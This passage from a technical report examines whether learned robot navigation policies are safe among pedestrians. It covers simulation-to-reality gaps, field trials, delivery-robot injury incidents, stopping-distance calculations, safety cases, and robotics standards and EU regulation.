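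Pham and colleagues tried the guard's two parts separately on one of the policies, ETP-R1, in the version of the test where contact stops the robot.

| Guard | Reached goal | Reached goal without any contact |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5% | 29.1% |
| Contact memory only | 57.6% | 29.1% |
| Depth check only | 52.9% | 39.2% |
| Both | 57.4% | 39.2% |
| Both replaced by the simulator's exact map | 62.6% | 61.3% |

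Contact memory helped the robot reach its destination, but only the depth check increased the number of trips without contact. The last row shows that better information about obstacles would help further.

With the full guard, obstacles blocked 62 to 98 per cent fewer movements across five policies. But the number of separate contacts rose for three of the five, in one case from 3.4 to 6.3 per episode. Pham and colleagues explain that the guard splits one long push against an obstacle into several short contacts. When they merged contacts that came close together, every policy had fewer contacts with the guard than without it.

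### The cost of stopping

A cautious filter often stops the robot when there is no danger. Nukapotula and colleagues tested their 17 conditions on recorded stretches of simulated driving. The conditions flagged 52 per cent of the stretches with contact between the robot and a person, and 22 per cent of those without. The shield avoids some of these false alarms by acting only when someone or something is close, but this helps less in a dense crowd, where someone is nearly always close.

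The robot's reaction time also matters. Nukapotula and colleagues also drove a wheeled robot around an office, using a simpler monitor that checked a 1 m clearance limit instead of the 17 conditions. After a violation, the robot received a new navigation goal in a median of 220 ms, during which someone walking at 1.3 m/s covers 0.29 m. A completely new plan took a median of 18 s. The monitor triggered 28 times in six runs, without any contact.

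Designers may also weaken a filter to keep the robot moving. After three depth warnings in a row, Pham and colleagues' guard lets the robot drive forward despite further warnings, until the policy proposes a forward movement that passes the depth check. This keeps a false alarm near furniture from trapping the robot. Among pedestrians, the same rule could send the robot into someone standing still.

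## Do simulated collision rates predict what happens among real people?

Most of the collision rates above come from simulators, and simulated rates have not reliably predicted how robots perform among real people. In the closest comparison so far, a policy succeeded in 98 per cent of simulated episodes but 79 per cent of real ones. Another policy did about as well on a real robot as in simulation. No published field test appears to have deliberately falsified pedestrian positions.

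### What simulators leave out

Some simplifications make the simulated collision rate too low, while others make it too high.

| Simplification | Likely error in the simulated collision rate |
|---|---|
| People step aside for the robot, as in ORCA | Too low if real people are distracted or block the robot |
| People walk straight on and ignore the robot | Too high if real people step aside |
| People walk at about 0.5 m/s | Too low |
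| Bodies are discs | Too high when people turn sideways to pass, too low for a leg or a bag that sticks out |
| Position errors are independent at each step | Too low, because successive errors partly cancel out |
| The robot detects everyone, without delay | Too low |
| There are no children, wheelchair users or groups | Probably too low |

Simulated collision rates can change considerably depending on whether the simulated people react to the robot. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space*, used reinforcement learning to train a policy on pedestrian movements taken from 33.8 hours of street videos. They tested it in 2,155 episodes from other cities. It hit a pedestrian in 4.4 per cent of episodes when people kept to their recorded paths, and in 1.8 per cent when a social force model made the same people react to the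 robot. A second policy, trained among people who reacted, hit someone in 21.1 per cent of episodes when people did not react and 7.6 per cent when they did.

The simulator can also register collisions that would not happen on a real street. When Wang and colleagues moved the simulated robot along the path of the person who had filmed the video, it collided with a pedestrian in 21 per cent of episodes. The people filming probably didn't bump into others that often. The simulated robot is a rectangle of 0.7 by 0.5 m, each pedestrian is a disc 0.5 m across, and the positions recovered from the video contain errors. Any of these could cause a close pass to be counted as a collision. Yao and colleagues used a simulator with even larger discs for pedestrians, 0.6 to 1 m across.

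Real people react to robots in different ways. *HEIGHT* (2024), which presents a policy trained by reinforcement learning, describes pedestrians as usually cautious around the robot, so its developers made all the simulated people keep a larger distance from the robot before running it in busy public spaces. But Han, Vanniasinghe and colleagues (*Ratatouille*, 2025) encountered people who deliberately blocked their robot and others who were looking at their phones. Liu and colleagues report that their robot reached its goals whether people reacted to it or ignored it, but failed when people deliberately blocked its path, which nobody had done in training.

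A simulator can also make people easier to avoid in tests than in training. *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* (2026) hid the robot from the simulated people during training, so that the policy had to do all the avoiding. It let them see the robot during the tests, which probably lowers the measured collision rate.

In *HEIGHT*'s main simulation, people prefer to walk at 0.4 to 0.6 m/s, less than half the typical walking speed, to suit a slow robot. They are also all taller than the robot's lidar, so it never misses anyone for being too short, whereas a real robot might miss a small child. For the busy public spaces, the developers simulated the robot's measured delays and the limits of its camera, which has a 120-degree view and detects people only between 1 and 15 m away.

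### Two simulators, two collision rates

Simulated collision rates can differ widely even between simulators. Wang and colleagues tested several policies in Arena, a simulator with realistic street scenes and pedestrians who react to the robot. Their policy hit a pedestrian in 13.8 per cent of episodes there, compared with 3.7 per cent in their own simulator. The policy from *HEIGHT* hit a pedestrian in 19.4 per cent of episodes in Arena, compared with 9 per cent in the simulator where its developers trained it.

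Much of the difference may come from how long the journeys took. Wang and colleagues' policy took about 12 s to reach its goal in their simulator and 46 s in Arena, so in both it hit a pedestrian about 0.3 times per 100 seconds. For *HEIGHT*, the figures are about 0.5 and 0.4 times per 100 seconds. The crowds differed too, so the close match may be partly luck. Still, a collision rate per episode means little without the episode's length, including when comparing a simulator with a robot.

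### The same method in simulation and on a robot

Few studies report success rates both in simulation and on a robot. Han and colleagues trained their policies to imitate a human driver, while the other studies in the table used reinforcement learning.

| Policy | Success in simulation | Success on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues, full version | 98.1% of 108 episodes | 19 of 24 (79%) |
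| Han and colleagues, basic version | 27.8% of 108 episodes | 9 of 24 (38%) |
| *HEIGHT* | 88% with 5–9 people, 97% with 0–4 | 28 of 30 (93%) |
| DRL-VO, tested by *HEIGHT*'s developers | 59% with 5–9 people, 82% with 0–4 | 17 of 30 (57%) |
| Wang and colleagues, recorded pedestrians in training | 81.2% of 160 episodes in Arena | 19 of 20 (95%) |
| Wang and colleagues, predicted pedestrians in training | 70.0% of 160 episodes in Arena | 15 of 20 (75%) |

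Han and colleagues' comparison is the most direct because they tested the same trained policy on similar paths in simulation and on a robot. The full version failed about eleven times as often on the robot. The 95 per cent interval for its success rate on the robot is wide, at about 60 to 91 per cent, because there were only 24 real episodes, but the whole interval is well below the 98 per cent success rate in simulation.

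The robot touched someone about once every 100 m. Han and colleagues describe many of these contacts as slight, with the robot clipping a person as it turned. The basic version often drove straight into people, and the researchers then paused the test so that the person could move away. A simulator that counts every contact equally would not distinguish slight contacts from these direct collisions.

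The real runs had four to six people and the simulated ones had up to nine, so a denser crowd does not obviously explain the gap. The simulator also lacked realistic sensor noise and delay, and its people followed ORCA, a third of them with a much smaller safety margin. The experiment does not separate the effects of these differences. Repeating the real runs with positions from motion capture would show how much of the gap came from the robot's sensing.

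On a real robot, *HEIGHT*'s policy succeeded more often than in simulation with 5 to 9 people, but slightly less often than in simulation with 0 to 4. The smaller crowd is the closer match, because the real tests had one or two people in a hallway and one to six in a lounge. DRL-VO did much worse on the robot than in simulation with that smaller crowd. *HEIGHT* attributes this to DRL-VO's large network, which had not learned enough in training, and to noise in people's estimated velocities, which only DRL-VO used.

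The comparison is also less direct than Han and colleagues'. *HEIGHT* added noise to positions in training and designed the simulated walking routes to match the real building. It says a policy needs further training in a simulator that resembles the place where the robot will operate before it can be moved to the robot. The good result on the robot therefore does not show that the benchmark's collision rate would hold in a new building.

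*HEIGHT*'s two failures in the lounge were collisions caused by wrong obstacle positions, but the obstacles were tables and chairs that had moved since the developers made the map. Even with no contact with a person in 30 runs, the true rate of such contact could be as high as about 10 per cent.

Wang and colleagues' real-world test was easier than Arena in some ways. The robot travelled only 8 to 10 m, through five scripted encounters in each of two places, and repeated each encounter twice. But the criterion was stricter: coming within 0.3 m of a pedestrian counted as a failure. The policy failed once, indoors, where the robot's 0.5 m/s speed limit left it too little time to get out of an approaching person's way.

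### Do the rankings carry over?

Simulation was better at ranking the learned policies than at predicting their success rates. In all three studies, whichever of the two learned policies in the table did better in simulation also did better on the robot.

A conventional planner was an exception to this pattern. In *HEIGHT*'s simulation with 5 to 9 people, the dynamic window approach, which treats people as ordinary obstacles, succeeded in only 16 per cent of episodes, far behind DRL-VO. On the robot, a standard navigation system that used the same approach succeeded in 23 of 30 runs, compared with 17 for DRL-VO. The robot's system also had a route planner, which may explain part of the reversal. In Wang and colleagues' real test, however, a different conventional controller succeeded in only 8 of 20 runs, far fewer than their learned policy.

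*SO-101 Bench* (2026), a benchmark for robot arms, makes a closer comparison by pairing each simulated episode with a real one. Every policy succeeded more often in simulation, by 9 to 31 percentage points, and the outcomes of paired episodes agreed 56 to 91 per cent of the time. In 57 pairs the policy succeeded only in simulation, and in 10 it succeeded only on the real robot. *SO-101 Bench* concludes that simulated success rates are an upper bound on real ones, but that policies rank the same way in both settings.

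That conclusion is harder to test among pedestrians because people do not repeat their movements exactly. Han and colleagues point out that someone who has already met one robot may react differently to the next. None of the three navigation studies matched individual simulated and real episodes, so they cannot show which episodes that succeed in simulation fail among real people.

Policies that use camera images can have a larger gap between simulated and real performance because simulated images may look unlike real ones. In *Vid2Sim* (2025), a baseline policy trained on images of reconstructed 3D scenes failed all 20 real trials in each of three tasks, one of which was to go straight.

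### Kilometres among people

SICNav has the most detailed field record of the systems considered here, although it is not a learned policy. Samavi and colleagues drove it around a university campus in Munich for 1 hour 52 minutes. A person took control 49 times, or about once every 137 m.

| Area | Distance | Average number of people detected | Takeovers | Distance per takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
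| Main campus | 3.75 km | 3.13 | 20 | 188 m |
| Pavements | 2.02 km | 2.72 | 27 | 75 m |
| Indoors | 0.96 km | 2.45 | 2 | 480 m |

Takeovers were most frequent on the pavements, although the main campus was busier. Samavi and colleagues think this is because the robot could not detect downward steps and sometimes tried to drive off the pavement. They do not give causes for the other takeovers or say whether the robot touched anyone.

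The takeovers cannot be converted into a collision rate, because an operator may step in to prevent a collision but may also interrupt a manoeuvre that would have been safe. The 49 takeovers do show that the robot still needed close supervision.

Learned policies have been measured over much shorter distances. Wang and colleagues' 19 successful runs covered about 180 m in total. *Learning Sidewalk Autopilot from Multi-Scale Imitation with Corrective Behavior Expansion* (2026) tested an imitation-trained policy on four outdoor routes of 20 to 400 m, by day and by night. One pedestrian crossed the robot's path twice on each route. The policy avoided the pedestrian 76 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for an earlier policy, CityWalker. On the 400 m route, an operator intervened 4 times with the new policy and 19 times with CityWalker.

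Other trials took place in real crowds but give examples rather than collision rates. *HEIGHT*'s robot drove through an atrium with 14 to 25 people and an outdoor area with more than 35. *Human-Human & Human-Robot Interaction Transformer (H2INT) for Robot Navigation* shows one collision-free run at an exhibition venue and calls for broader field studies with measured results. *DRL-TH* (2025) describes a robot that avoided pedestrians and cyclists in dense crowds, and *NavIsaacLab* (2026) describes runs in a crowded lobby and a school corridor.

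Han and colleagues also took their robot to a public food court at lunchtime. It often moved smoothly through the crowd, but it sometimes hit people. In one case a person jumped in front of it, and in another the robot clipped someone while turning around them. They don't report how far the robot traveled or how many contacts it made, so the collision rate is unknown.

### Injuries involving delivery robots

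Delivery robots encounter the public far more than research robots do. The accounts of the incidents below do not establish whether a learned policy was steering, so they are evidence of the harm a robot can do but not of how safe learned policies are.

In Arizona, a 73-year-old parking attendant sued the delivery company Starship Technologies after one of its robots allegedly knocked her down, according to Gazeta.ru's *Женщина подала в суд после того, как ее сбил робот-доставщик* (2026), which relays a New York Post report. She says the robot was moving ahead of her when it suddenly turned round and hit her. It then allegedly moved towards her again as she lay on the ground. The police report recorded a cut about 10 cm long on her arm, and her representatives say she also fractured her spine. The article gives no technical cause.

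A cyclist says that a robot built by Avride and delivering for Uber Eats cut in front of him in Jersey City in October 2025. *“배달 로봇 때문에 뇌진탕·골절” 자전거 타다 추락한 30대 美남성, 소송 예고* (이, 2026) reports that he alleges a concussion and a broken collarbone and plans to sue. Avride acknowledged the incident but declined to discuss details because of the legal proceedings. Avride says on its website that ultrasonic sensors stop the robot immediately when something unexpected appears in its path.

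A simulator that counts only contact between the robot and pedestrians would also miss injuries that the robot causes without touching anyone. In October 2026, for example, a delivery robot in Tallinn entered a crossing on a red light and a bus driver braked sharply. Standing passengers fell, and up to nine people were injured, according to Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026). The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, an entry in an online collection of incidents, reports Starship's explanation that the robot had misread the signal because of the night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the alignment of the traffic lights.

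In March 2026, delivery robots from Serve Robotics and Coco Robotics smashed into glass bus shelters in Chicago on consecutive days. Nobody was hurt. Popular Science's *Delivery robots keep crashing into bus shelters* reports that the Serve robot was almost halfway past the shelter when it suddenly veered into it. Neither company had explained its crash when the article was published.

After their robots crashed into bus shelters, Serve and Coco both cited their safety records. Serve claims to have made hundreds of thousands of deliveries since 2025 without a serious incident (CBS News, *Delivery robot goes viral after crashing into West Town bus shelter*). Coco claims more than a million miles of deliveries and says none of its robots had hit such a structure before (CBS News, *Second delivery robot crashes into bus shelter, this time in Old Town*). The organiser of a petition against the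 robots says people have used it to report hundreds of incidents.

None of these claims gives a rate of contact with pedestrians. Serve's claim depends on what the company considers serious, and Coco's is about structures, not people. The petition lists complaints but doesn't record how far the robots drove.

### Falsified positions outside a simulator

None of the field trials described here used deliberately falsified pedestrian positions. Fan and colleagues attacked a physical robot, but it drove around a track without pedestrians. Samavi and colleagues added position noise only in simulation.

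Every field trial includes some natural position error, but the robot records only its own estimate of where people are. When Han and colleagues' robot clipped someone in the food court, the tracker may have been wrong, the data may have been late, or the policy may have left too little room. Distinguishing these causes would require an independent record of the person's position.

It is therefore unknown how much false positions would raise the collision rate among real people. Real people might step aside and prevent some of the collisions that Wu and colleagues' attacks caused in simulation. But a robot that swerves to avoid someone who isn't there is hard to predict, so people might step into its path.

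*TASC* reports a test in which a real robot drove at half speed among five virtual pedestrians that existed only in its map. The paper stresses that this does not show how the policy would perform among real people, whom the robot would have to detect. A tester could use the same set-up to give the robot wrong positions for the virtual pedestrians without putting anyone at risk, but the test would still leave out how real people react.

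## What would have to be shown before such a policy is trusted around people?

No field test has measured how a learned policy performs when pedestrian positions are wrong, so the argument for trusting one has to combine several kinds of evidence. Engineers call this argument a safety case, which is a series of linked claims, each with its own evidence. None of the studies described so far supports all of the claims.

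| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The robot works only in stated conditions | Limits on crowd density, walking speed, lighting and floor, and tests that the robot stops when it leaves them |
| Position errors stay within a bound ε | Comparison with an independent reference in those conditions, including missed people |
| Contact is rare and gentle enough | A maximum rate for each severity of contact, chosen before testing |
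| The policy keeps to that rate up to ε and slows or stops beyond it | The same scenes with errors from zero to well above ε |
| An attacker within stated limits cannot defeat the defence | Attacks by people who know the network and the defence |
| A separate function stops the robot when the policy fails | Measured stopping distances and tests with deliberately bad commands |
| The operator notices when a claim stops being true | Monitoring, with rules for withdrawing the robot |

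One weak claim can account for most of the total risk. Suppose the position error exceeds ε in 1 of 1,000 encounters with a pedestrian, and the policy then always gives a dangerous command. When the error is within ε, 30,000 test encounters without a collision limit the policy's collision rate to about 1 in 10,000, by the rule of three. If the stopping function misses 1 dangerous command in 50, independently of the policy's errors, the robot hits someone at most about once in 45,000 encounters. At 1,000 encounters a day, that is at most about one collision every six or seven weeks. If the stopping function relies on the same false position and fails whenever the policy does, the robot could hit someone about once a day.

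Running ten times as many tests within the bound would lower this estimate by only 8 per cent, because most of the risk comes from errors beyond the bound. The developer would gain more from measuring the robot's position errors better.

### How much contact is tolerable?

The collision limit should be set per hour or per kilometre, because an operator can't tell from a rate per simulated episode how often the robot will hit someone in a working day. Han and colleagues' robot touched someone about once every 100 m. At that rate, a delivery robot would touch someone about 50 times in 5 km.

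The limit also has to depend on the severity of the contact. A rough measure is the energy that the robot and the person absorb in a head-on collision. If both can move freely and don't bounce apart, it is

E = ½ · m·mₚ/(m + mₚ) · v²,

where m and mₚ are the masses of the robot and the person, and v is their closing speed. For a 60 kg robot and a 75 kg person walking towards it at 1.3 m/s, the energy is 88 joules with the robot at 1 m/s, 54 joules at 0.5 m/s and 28 joules with the robot at rest.

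The same impact energy can cause a bruise or a serious injury, depending on the robot's edges, where it hits the person and whether it pins them against a wall. Falls matter too, since people fell in all three injury reports described earlier.

For industrial robots, ISO/TS 15066 already sets maximum contact forces and pressures for each part of the body, based on tests of when healthy adult volunteers began to feel pain. The revised ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, incorporates this specification, according to The Robot Report. These limits may not protect children or frail people, and contact within them could still make someone fall.

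An operator might accept a light touch once every 100 hours, but a contact that knocks someone down only once every million hours. By the rule of three, 300 hours without a touch would support the first limit at 95 per cent confidence. The second would require 3 million hours without knocking anyone down, which would take 100 robots working ten hours a day more than eight years.

### How much room does the robot need to stop?

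A robot at speed v travels vt during its reaction time t and a further v²/(2a) while braking at a. The pedestrian keeps walking at speed vₚ until the robot has stopped. If the pedestrian may also be closer than measured by ε, the measured gap must be at least

d = vt + v²/(2a) + vₚ(t + v/a) + ε.

A robot moving at 1 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.3 s and braking at 1 m/s², takes 1.3 s and 0.8 m to stop. A pedestrian approaching at 1.3 m/s covers 1.69 m in that time. With a position error of 0.3 m, the robot has to start reacting when the measured gap is about 2.8 m.

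| Case | Robot travels | Pedestrian travels | Gap needed, with 0.3 m error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot at 1 m/s | 0.80 m | 1.69 m | 2.8 m |
| Robot at 0.5 m/s | 0.28 m | 1.04 m | 1.6 m |
| Robot at 1 m/s, braking at 2 m/s² | 0.55 m | 1.04 m | 1.9 m |
| Robot at 1 m/s, reacting in 0.1 s | 0.60 m | 1.43 m | 2.3 m |
| Robot at 1 m/s, person running at 3 m/s | 0.80 m | 3.90 m | 5.0 m |

Halving the robot's speed cuts its stopping distance by about two thirds but the whole gap by only 42 per cent, because the pedestrian covers most of that gap. Braking twice as hard does almost as much, but it could tip a tall robot or throw off its load.

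Reaction time includes the time taken to sense a person. Plozza and colleagues' tracker needed five scans, or a quarter of a second, to report a new person. If the 0.3 s figure leaves out this delay, the robot and the pedestrian come another 0.58 m closer before the robot reacts.

Visibility can also limit the robot's speed. If the robot can see only 1 m past a corner and someone may walk out towards it, the formula gives a speed limit of about 0.18 m/s. The operating conditions therefore need to state a speed limit for each place and a maximum walking speed for the people there.

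### At rest at any contact

A pedestrian can still walk into a robot that has braked in time and stopped. The formula therefore supports a weaker goal than avoiding all contact. The robot must be at rest whenever contact occurs, which roboticists call passive safety. A developer can test it without predicting where people will go, as long as nobody moves faster than the assumed speed.

CARRL's main experiment cannot show whether a policy would stop the robot before contact, because the simulated robot could not stop. Future tests should record the robot's speed at each contact. A robot that makes contact in 5 per cent of episodes, but is always stationary when it does, may be less dangerous than one that collides at full speed in 1 per cent.

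A stationary robot can still injure people. Someone looking at a phone can trip over a low robot, and one that stops on a crossing can block a wheelchair or make a driver brake. The Jersey City cyclist says a robot cut in front of him. It might not have helped if the robot had then stopped in his path, because a cyclist travelling at 5 m/s who reacts in one second and brakes at 3 m/s² needs 9.2 m to stop.

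A stricter goal, passive friendly safety, requires the robot to stop where people still have room to avoid it. A pedestrian walking at 1.3 m/s who reacts in half a second and slows at 2 m/s² needs about 1.1 m to stop. Unlike the weaker goal, this one requires assumptions about people's attention and reactions.

### Tests beyond the bound and against informed attackers

Tests with position errors above ε are useful even though the developer expects few errors that large. They can show whether the robot slows down as its information gets worse or continues at full speed, as Wu and colleagues' robot appears to have done. A developer could set ε at 0.3 m, test at 0.45, 0.6 and 1 m, and require the robot to be stationary in nearly every contact at the larger values.

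The attackers should know which defence they face, because each has its own weakness. If a correction relies on velocities, they would falsify the velocities too. They could attack an adaptive margin by leaving the positions correct until the margin had shrunk, then making one large change. With the earlier example settings, a margin shrinks from 0.5 m to 0.1 m after 40 successful predictions.

Li and colleagues list jamming as well as false signals among sensor attacks, so the tests should also blind a sensor at the worst moment. Attackers may also exploit the stopping function, for example by faking an obstacle so that the robot stops halfway across a road.

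### When should an operator withdraw the robot?

Before the first accident, the operator needs a rule for when to suspend the fleet. Suppose the tolerable rate is one contact with a person per 10,000 hours and the fleet works 10,000 hours a month. At that rate, four or more contacts would occur by chance in about 2 per cent of months. Suspending the fleet after four contacts in a month would therefore cause few false alarms, but four people would have to be hit before the fleet was stopped.

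Near misses and emergency stops are more frequent than contacts and can give an earlier warning. Disagreement between sensors, or a rise in the number of people the tracker loses, can do the same. A contact that causes serious injury should suspend the robot at once, whatever the monthly count.

To catch errors in obstacle positions, the operator would need to keep raw sensor data and periodically check the robot's estimates against an independent reference, such as cameras at surveyed positions along part of its route. A new version of the network also needs new evidence of safety, since retraining can change its behaviour in situations where the old version was safe.

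### Standards for service robots and their sensors

ISO 13482 is the main international safety standard for service robots. The 2014 edition covers personal care robots. Its replacement, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, also covers professional and commercial service robots but excludes industrial and medical robots. It was still a final draft awaiting approval in June 2026.

An earlier draft, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), has clauses on collisions, autonomous decisions, and localisation and navigation. The last two each cover safe design, protective measures, information for users and verification. According to CEN's *Robotics* (2024), the draft has no requirements for service robots that operate in road traffic or carry people, so a delivery robot that crosses streets would need further evidence for those crossings.

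UL 3300, a North American standard for service, communication, information, education and entertainment robots, covers the safety of the whole product, including electrical and fire hazards. UL 4600, first published in 2020, is closer to the chain of claims above. It covers autonomous products, mainly self-driving vehicles, and requires developers to write a safety case and monitor its assumptions after release. It sets no maximum collision rate, so the developer still has to choose and defend one.

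A separate group of standards covers the stopping function. IEC 61496 sets requirements for devices that detect people, including laser scanners. ISO 13849-1 uses performance levels a to e to grade control functions that protect people. Level d permits between one dangerous failure per ten million hours and one per million hours. At the higher rate, 1,000 robots working ten hours a day would have three or four dangerous failures of the stopping function a year. Each would matter only if the robot needed to stop before someone repaired the fault.

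These rates cover equipment failures, such as a broken component. They do not include cases where a working scanner misses a person who is above or below its scanning plane. The calculation also suits neural networks poorly, because a network can give a dangerous command even when every component works as designed.

*A3 Announces Revises Standard for Industrial Robot Safety* reports that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, which covers industrial robots, adds cybersecurity requirements and robot classes, each with its own requirements for safety functions.

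### What European law requires

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. It exempts machines built for temporary research use in laboratories, but a trial in a public food court would not obviously qualify. Several of its requirements bear directly on false pedestrian positions:

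- Autonomous mobile machines must work in an enclosed, protected zone, detect people and obstacles nearby, or do both. On a public pavement, only detection is practical.
- Control systems must withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that could cause a hazard, where appropriate to the risks.
- A device that communicates with the machine must not cause a hazardous situation, and manufacturers must protect safety-critical software and data against accidental or intentional corruption.
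- Where relevant, the machine must have a supervisory function through which a person receives information and can stop it remotely. The machine must not be able to operate while this function is inactive.

A false position sent by another robot appears to fall under the rule on communicating devices. A laser aimed at the lidar fits better under the rule on malicious attempts on the control system. Neither rule gives an error bound, a list of attacks or a permitted collision rate, so the manufacturer has to derive these from a risk assessment.

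The Machinery Regulation also forbids a machine from changing its own settings in ways that could lead to a hazardous situation. An adaptive safety margin would need careful limits to comply, because it can shrink while the position error stays large.

Under the regulation, safety functions that rely on machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" face a stricter assessment, in which an independent body must take part. The regulation's list of definitions does not include this phrase, so it is unclear whether it covers a policy whose weights stay fixed after training. It is also debatable whether the policy performs a safety function. It probably does if the robot depends on it to avoid pedestrians. If a conventional scanner stops the robot whatever the policy commands, the manufacturer can argue that only the scanner performs a safety function.

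The Digital Omnibus on AI changes how the EU's AI Act applies to these machines by moving machinery into a group of products that mostly follow their own sector's law (Council of the European Union, 2026). The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that, in principle, a manufacturer will not need one assessment under the AI Act for the learned component and another for the whole machine.

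The European Commission must instead add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation. These must reflect the AI Act's provisions on robustness, cybersecurity, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. The AI Act's own high-risk rules start to apply to AI in other regulated products on the same date, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Unless the Commission acts early, the Machinery Regulation will apply for about 18 months without the added requirements.

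The amended AI Act also narrows what counts as a safety component, excluding software used only for efficiency or convenience unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A manufacturer therefore cannot exclude a navigation policy just by calling it a route optimiser. The manufacturer has to show that the robot stays safe when the policy fails.

Trials among the public may become easier to arrange, because the Council of the European Union's text allows member states to permit real-world tests of AI in machinery once they have adopted detailed rules and notified the Commission. If a robot already on the market presents a risk, national authorities must require the company to correct, withdraw or recall it, even if the robot complies with every requirement.

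DIN's *Robotik* (2024), the German edition of the draft ISO standard, has an annex that links its clauses to the Machinery Regulation. If the EU formally recognises the final version, manufacturers who follow it would be presumed to meet the requirements it covers. They would still need evidence for hazards outside its scope, such as road traffic.

### Proof, testing or a conventional stop?

A developer could base most of the safety case on mathematical proof. A proof can cover every obstacle position within the error bound, including those that no tester or attacker has tried. This matters most for errors crafted by an attacker, because they have no natural frequency that a test could measure.

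Proof works best for a simple function, such as the stopping-distance formula, which has five quantities that engineers can measure or limit. CARRL's certificate covers a much more complicated policy, but it limits the loss in estimated reward, not the chance of contact. Neither method can prove that the real position error stays within ε or that the sensors will detect the person at all.

Testing the complete robot can reveal problems that nobody accounted for in a proof. *HEIGHT*'s robot, for example, hit tables and chairs that had moved since its developers made the map. Field tests also include people's real reactions, so they are the best evidence of how often contact ordinarily occurs in the places tested.

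Operating hours without contacts are weak evidence about rare injuries and future attackers, and software updates make that evidence weaker. If 100 robots work ten hours a day and receive a new network every month, each version accumulates about 30,000 hours. If no contacts occur in that time, the record rules out a rate above one in 10,000 hours, which is far from one in a million. A developer could count hours from earlier versions only after showing that the update did not make the policy less safe.

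The remaining option is a conventional safety layer, such as a safety-rated scanner that stops the robot independently of the policy. Its main advantage is that engineers already know how to test its sensors, electronics and brakes, and don't have to explain the network's decisions. To check that safety doesn't depend on the policy, a tester could replace it with a program that always commands the most dangerous movement. If the robot still stops before every contact, a policy error can cause delays and awkward behaviour but can't make the robot hit someone while moving in the conditions tested.

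That test does not cover falls over a stationary robot, attacks on the scanner or people outside its scanning plane. The layer also needs a clear zone 1.6 m long when the robot moves at 0.5 m/s. If the robot and each person are treated as discs of 0.3 m radius, nobody's centre may be inside a strip 1.2 m wide. At one person per square metre, with people at random positions, this strip is empty only 14 per cent of the time, so the robot would wait most of the time.

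A designer could shorten the zone to 0.58 m by assuming that people stand still, and the zone would then be empty about half the time. But someone might walk into the robot while it is still moving, and preventing that contact would again depend on the learned policy.
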